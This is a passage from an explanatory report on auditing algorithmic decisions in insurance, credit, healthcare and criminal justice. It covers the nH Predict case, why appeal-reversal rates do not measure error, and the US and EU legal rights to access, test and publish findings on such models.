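The order covers documents dating back to 2017. UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict in July 2019, so the plaintiffs can compare its practices before and after. The court cited a Senate report that the company's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and its program, nH Predict. The company introduced both together, so the increase does not show how much nH Predict contributed.

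### Why reversed denials are not an error rate

The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Potter explains that the first allegation is the source of the 90% error rate that news reports and social media posts often attribute to nH Predict.

Out of 100,000 denials, these figures would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were correct, to 99.98%, if none were. This is another case of selective labels. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the 90% reversal rate too high an estimate of the error rate for all denials. But some patients with strong cases may be too ill to appeal, so an auditor cannot assume that the unappealed denials were correct.

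A higher appeal rate would narrow the range only slightly. Across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of 3.2 million denials of advance approval and won more than 80% of those appeals, according to Potter. If every reversal corrected a mistake, between about 10% and about 98% of all the denials were wrong.

Even a complete count of wrong denials would not give the program's error rate. A reviewer may reverse a denial because of new medical evidence, or because an employee misapplied the prediction. The count would also leave out patients whose coverage continued. To measure the program's accuracy, an auditor would have to compare its predictions with the care that patients needed. The length of their stays is a poor substitute because some patients leave when the insurer stops paying.

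An auditor could estimate the share of wrong denials by having independent doctors review a random sample. With 300 cases, the margin of error would be at most about 6 percentage points. The court also chose 300 for the staff names, but its order does not require a random sample or a medical review.

### What a court order costs

A court can compel a company to hand over evidence that it would not give a journalist or academic, and witnesses must answer under oath. Sworn statements also give opponents specific claims to check. For example, the New York laboratory said in a sworn statement that its change to FST had not affected the methodology.

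Court-ordered access takes time. UnitedHealth had 21 days to comply with the March order, but in May the court gave it an extension. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether the company could add a new defence, and the plaintiffs complained in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that it had largely refused a later request for pricing documents. By September, when UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), estates had replaced two plaintiffs who were still named in their own right in February.

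The plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other patients. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) allows fact-finding until March 2027 and requires the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, more than four years after it began.

Secrecy can also limit who benefits from court-ordered access. The protective order in New York kept the experts' findings on FST from the public until 2017, although the laboratory had used the program in more than a thousand other cases.

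A verdict in the UnitedHealth case may not settle whether nH Predict is accurate. The plaintiffs could win even if its predictions were accurate, by proving that the program made decisions the company had promised to leave to clinical staff and physicians. They could also lose because staff made the decisions, even if the predictions were wrong.

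## Legal rights of access in the three fields

The court orders in New York, New Jersey and Minnesota gave evidence to the parties in particular cases. Other laws give access to supervisors, to the people a model scores, or to anyone who asks, without requiring a lawsuit.

### Bank and insurance supervisors

US bank examiners have the widest access to credit models. Federal law lets them inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. Their powers extend to services that outside companies perform for a bank, so they may be able to see a vendor's formula even when the bank cannot. Neither the examiners nor the bank may normally publish the results, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts examination reports from disclosure. The public usually learns of a problem only if the regulator takes formal action.

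In April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced their guidance on managing model risk. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. The new guidance still covers validation, monitoring and vendors' products, but it is not enforceable, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with assets above $30 billion.

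The guidance excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision. It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical basis, probably including Earnest's former rule of automatically refusing certain non-citizens. Examiners can still ask for the same files but have fewer written expectations to compare them with.

State regulators supervise insurers, and in 2025 their association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, drafted an AI Systems Evaluation Tool for a group of states to pilot. The tool is a set of questionnaires about how widely an insurer uses AI, how it manages the risks, and which models and data it uses for important decisions. Regulators use it under their existing examination powers, and state laws generally keep examination papers confidential. Insurers write the answers themselves, so a regulator would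 need further tests to learn how accurate a model is. The tool is of little use for programs that Medicare Advantage plans use, such as nH Predict, because federal law leaves states little say over those plans beyond licensing and solvency.

### Explanations for applicants

A US lender that refuses an application must send the applicant a notice within 30 days that either gives the main reasons or explains how to request them. The lender does not have to reveal its formula or explain how a factor lowered the score. Applicants may publish these notices, but even many notices citing high debt would not show an auditor whether the lender approved other people with the same debt.

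European law requires more when a computer makes the decision. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a significant decision that is fully automated. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had withheld its weights as a trade secret. The court rejected the argument, which credit agencies had long relied on, that they only calculated scores and the lender made the decision.

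In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month contract by an Austrian phone company after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula alone would not be enough, but it could be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result, for instance that the customer would have passed with one missed payment instead of three.

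That explanation is like a single paired query that the company chooses and runs. It can help the customer find a mistake or improve their score, but it does not show how the model treats different groups.

The court also ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides what the customer may see. It also held that national law cannot contain a general rule denying access to trade secrets.

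### Pooling individual requests

The GDPR also entitles people to a copy of their personal data, usually free and within a month. They can give these copies to researchers, who can build a dataset without the company's cooperation. In 2018 the OpenSCHUFA project asked people in Germany to request their SCHUFA files and donate them, and journalists at Der Spiegel and Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed the donated files.

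People who donate their files to researchers are not a random sample. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 people have an error in their credit file, and 5% of them donate their files, compared with 1% of the other 9,000. Researchers would receive 50 files with errors and 90 without, and might conclude that 36% of files contain errors when the true share is 10%.

Donated files are better evidence of how the inputs affect the score, because the formula scores a file the same way whether or not its owner later donates it. An auditor can also use them as comparison queries to check whether a provider gives auditors and customers the same answers.

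In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that patients do not have to give reasons when asking for a first free copy of their medical records. This helps people who want to donate data. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse or charge for requests that abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. Companies might use this to refuse or charge for requests made for pooled research, depending on how courts read "abuse".

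### The same approval gap under different laws

Until July 2026, US credit regulations included a disparate impact test, officially called the "effects test". Upstart's monitor searched for alternative models because of this test.

The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removed the test. The agency published the rule on 22 April, largely unchanged from its November 2025 proposal, with an effective date of 21 July. Under the new text, a neutral criterion counts as discrimination only if it works as a proxy that the lender designed or applied intending to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic.

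The invented lender at the start of this report approved 80% of group A and 60% of group B. Suppose the groups differ in race:

| Law | What could make the 20-point gap unlawful |
|---|---|
| US credit law, under the old regulation | The lender has no sufficient business need, or could meet it about as well with a smaller gap |
| US credit law, under the new regulation | The lender intended to treat the groups differently |
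| US Fair Housing Act, if the loans are mortgages | An effect without sufficient justification |
| EU equality law | A neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification |

The gap and its margin of error are the same in every row, but the auditor needs different evidence to show a violation. The most useful evidence under the old regulation was often another model with a smaller gap, but the auditor now needs evidence of intent, such as design documents or the internal messages that Massachusetts obtained from Earnest.

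The new regulation's interpretation of the law is disputed. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the ban covers disparate impact. In a 2015 housing case, the court stressed that laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and not only to the actor's mindset. The CFPB argues that the credit law has no such text.

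Opponents reply that the court applied disparate impact to a section of the Fair Housing Act that is worded much like the credit law. The CFPB answers that this section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless without disparate-impact liability, and that the credit law has no comparable exemption. Opponents also cite congressional reports from the 1970s that endorsed looking at effects. These reports are good evidence of what some legislators wanted, but courts now usually give more weight to a law's text. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges do not have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so either side could win.

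On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community developers asked a federal court in Massachusetts to overturn the changes, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's headline, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*, indicates that this is the second such lawsuit.

Enforcement now depends more on the states. According to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026), the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped bringing disparate-impact claims. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that in September, 14 state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending. A lender could therefore face a disparate-impact claim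 in one state for a practice that federal agencies no longer pursue.

Two other changes affect what outsiders can measure. The April rule narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying to cover words and images, but not decisions such as where to open branches. One commenter pointed out that people who never apply do not appear as denials in the public mortgage records. A May rule removes prices and reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*.

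Lenders can also keep some of their own tests from regulators and applicants. If a lender sends pairs of testers to its branches and corrects any likely violations they find, federal law generally prevents a government agency or an applicant from using the results against it. This privilege encourages lenders to look for problems, but it does not cover a statistical analysis of existing loan files.

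### Medical devices and hospital software

A company that wants to sell an AI-based medical device in the United States usually has to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a description of the device and evidence that it is safe and effective. Most companies use the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. They then either provide a summary for publication or promise to send their safety and effectiveness information within 30 days to anyone who asks. Either way, they can leave out trade secrets.

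Anyone may publish and criticise this information, but it rarely includes patient-level data or the model. Hospital researchers recalculated the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model under another definition of the illness, but an outsider usually cannot do the same for a device using this information alone. Some software also avoids FDA review. For example, a program that advises clinicians may not count as a device if it meets several conditions, including that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

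A separate federal rule covers prediction tools in electronic health records. ASTP/ONC, the office that certifies these record systems, explains in its guide *Decision support interventions* that a developer who supplies such a tool as part of a certified product must include "source attributes", such as information about the tool's output, training data and validation. The developer gives this information to its customers, so an outside auditor usually needs a hospital's help to see it. The duty does not cover a tool that a hospital buys separately from another company.

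The office proposed cutting back these requirements in a rule known as HTI-5 (Federal Register, 2025). Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the proposal would remove the source attributes, which the office calls the "model card", and related risk-management requirements. The office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The change would apply from the date of a final rule, according to ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, and the existing requirements continue until then.

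Auditors could use model cards even if clinicians rarely read them. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the racial gap in the care-management score because they knew that the model predicted cost, and a model card contains that kind of information.

Hospitals can often publish what they find in their own records if they protect patients' privacy. Federal law also forbids developers of certified record systems from using contracts to stop customers from discussing the software's usability, its security or their experiences with it.

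### Defendants and public records

Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, argued that a judge should not have considered his COMPAS score at sentencing because he could not challenge a secret formula. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that he could check the questionnaire answers and public records behind his score. The court also barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required reports containing a score to warn that the developer keeps the weights secret.

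Checking the inputs catches only some errors, and would not have revealed the swapped formulas in OxRec.

Idaho gives defendants much more access. A 2019 law opens the data and documents behind pretrial risk tools to public inspection, auditing and testing. Defendants may see all the calculations behind their own scores, and developers cannot use trade secrecy to block disclosure in a criminal case. But the law covers only tools that inform decisions about bail and release before trial, so it would not have helped a defendant like Loomis, whose score the court considered at sentencing.

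Journalists and researchers elsewhere can use public records laws, as ProPublica did in Florida, and may publish what they receive. These laws differ between states and commonly exempt trade secrets. The federal law has a similar exemption, which the Supreme Court interpreted broadly in 2019. A request covers only records the agency holds, and an agency may have thousands of scores, a user manual and a validation study but no copy of the vendor's code. Agencies could avoid this problem by requiring auditor access in their purchase contracts.

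### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess creditworthiness or the risk of reoffending as high-risk, along with many AI-based medical devices. It creates several rights of access:

| Who | What they may demand | From whom | May they publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act | Documentation and the data used to train and test the system | Developer | Not trade secrets or other confidential material |
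| The same regulator | Source code, if it needs the code to check compliance and other evidence is insufficient | Developer | Not trade secrets or other confidential material |
| Public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body | Information and documents held or obtained under the Act | Market surveillance authority | Not trade secrets or other confidential material |
| Person affected by a decision | Explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Deployer | Yes |

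Academics and journalists have no right under these provisions to demand a company's files.

The European Union amended the Act in July 2026. The old and new texts in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* show that equality bodies and similar authorities must now request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the company if necessary. Under the old text, they could request documents themselves and tell that authority afterwards. The change could slow an investigation, but it also means a small equality body does not have to argue with a developer alone. If the documents are not enough to show whether someone broke the law, the body can still ask the authority to organise technical tests of the system.

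The amendment also delayed most obligations for high-risk systems. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the obligations' original deadline. Credit assessment and law enforcement systems now have until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Systems covered by product safety laws, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Until those dates, an authority cannot expect a developer to have the documents that the Act will require. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities have a separate, later deadline.

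Another provision makes independent bias tests harder. The Act lets developers use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias when no other data would work, and the 2026 amendment extends this permission to deployers. But other parties may not receive or access the data. A hospital could check its own model for ethnic bias but could not rely on this provision to give the same records to a university for a second test. The university might instead send its analysis code to the hospital and receive only the totals, but it would have to trust that the hospital had run the code on the right records.

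### Testing without permission

An auditor with no right of access may still try to test a system from outside, but this can be legally risky. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give an insured bank false information to influence a loan decision. An academic who submitted invented loan applications to a bank could break this law even if they never intended to take the money.

Testers who compare how lenders treat different customers usually enquire about a loan without applying for one. This avoids a false application, but the testers may never reach the scoring model. They can show that a loan officer gave one customer less help than another, but not that the model scored them differently. The CFPB warned against applying the findings of its 2024 pilot of this method in small-business lending to the wider market or to specific lenders.

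Websites usually forbid fake accounts in their terms of service. In 2020 a federal court in Washington, D.C., considered a case brought by researchers who wanted to use invented profiles to test job sites for discrimination. It concluded that breaking a site's terms would not by itself violate the main US law on computer crime. The site's owner could still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract.

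### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies object that access would let competitors copy their models. This is a reasonable objection to publishing a valuable formula, but a weaker one to showing it to a regulator or an expert bound by a court order. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, an authority or a judge sees the secret first, and the AI Act allows access to source code only as a last resort. Testing without the source code would sometimes be enough. For example, a test with an invented person could have exposed OxRec's swapped formulas. The hidden function in New York's DNA software would have been much harder to find that way, because testers would not have known which samples triggered it.

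Some developers also warn that people could manipulate a model once they knew how it worked. A borrower might open or close accounts just to raise a score, but a defendant cannot change his age or past convictions. The objection is therefore much weaker for criminal-justice tools that rely mainly on a person's history.

Secure rooms, where auditors work with files they cannot take away, can protect a formula without preventing a serious audit. The dispute over inspecting TrueAllele's code showed that this depends on the conditions of access. An auditor needs to be able to run the program, search the code and consult other specialists under the same duty of confidentiality.

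A regulator can also publish its conclusions and keep the details in a confidential annex, which protects the company but prevents readers from checking the work. New York's Department of Financial Services, for example, left the regression results and the list of control variables out of its report on the Apple Card. It could have published both without revealing Goldman Sachs's formula, or let a second reviewer see them in confidence.

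Privacy needs different safeguards, because people can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed. Researchers can usually take totals out of secure rooms but not individual records, and often they cannot take out small counts either. The US agency that runs Medicare, for instance, bars researchers who use its data from publishing counts of 1 to 10 patients. If a model denied extra care to six of the ten patients in a small ethnic group, an auditor could find the disparity but could not publish the figures. Combining several years or hospitals might raise the counts above the limit, but could also hide a problem that occurred in only one of them.
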